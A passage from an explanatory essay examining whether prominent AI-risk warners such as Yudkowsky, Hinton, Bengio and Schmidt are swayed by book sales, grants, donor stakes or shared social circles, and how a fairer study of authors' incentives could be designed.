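People without shares in AI companies can still gain from warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares sell books, and so do Bender and Hanna, who gain if readers believe that the danger is exaggerated. Book earnings are usually small compared with the value of such shares. An author who earned $3 a copy on 100,000 copies would make $300,000, whereas Schmidt's reported 1% of Anthropic would have been worth about $15 billion at the price of its public offering. Reputation may matter more than book earnings, because Yudkowsky would find it humiliating to admit that he had spent his career on a mistake.

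Grants are a more serious problem. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Coxon, who plans to work for a non-profit, has promised his OpenAI money to the same field.

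Some donors who worry about AI also own shares in AI companies. A safety organisation that hopes for their money has a reason to warn about AI, but it also has a reason not to demand a ban, which could make those shares almost worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares demand a ban despite that incentive.

Some of the outsiders also have links to the executives. Schmidt Sciences was an early funder of Bengio's LawZero. Bengio had already been warning about AI for two years, so the grant cannot explain his views, but he has closer ties to Schmidt than the first table suggests.

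### Whether they reached their views independently

Many of the people who warn about AI also know one another. Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks for decades and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Schmidt wrote his deterrence proposal with the director of the Center for AI Safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before Coxon resigned, he met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague known for his forecasts about AI, who told him that leaving was the right decision. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the July letter, so its thousand signatories did not each decide independently to speak out.

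If one disinterested expert's warning raises a listener's estimate of a danger from 30% to 72%, as in the earlier example, a second expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to 94%. If the second expert had simply trusted the first, the estimate should stay at 72%. Hinton and Bengio are probably between these two cases, since each can judge the technology for himself but they have read the same papers and discussed the same fears.

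People in the same circle can disagree about these dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed fears of extinction. He was working for Meta when he accused other companies of spreading fear, so his disagreement has a possible commercial motive that Hinton's and Bengio's warnings lack.

### The limits of chosen cases

In the first table, two of the five people with a large stake warn of catastrophe, compared with four of the seven without one. We cannot conclude anything from these proportions, because adding a few more academic sceptics would reverse the comparison. Hinton's case is enough to refute the claim that people warn about AI only because they profit from it, but we cannot tell from a dozen famous people whether a stake makes someone somewhat more likely to warn.

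A fairer test would include every general book on AI from a large publisher since 2021. One group of researchers would record each author's investments and jobs without reading the books. Another would rate the books' claims about particular dangers, with the authors' names removed.

People's views about the dangers of AI can affect whether they take or keep a stake in it. Hinton and Coxon both left AI companies because they were worried. When some of the most alarmed insiders leave, the remaining insiders look calmer as a group. Other people join AI companies because they already think the technology will be powerful and dangerous. To separate these effects from the influence of money, researchers would need to know what each author believed before acquiring a stake.
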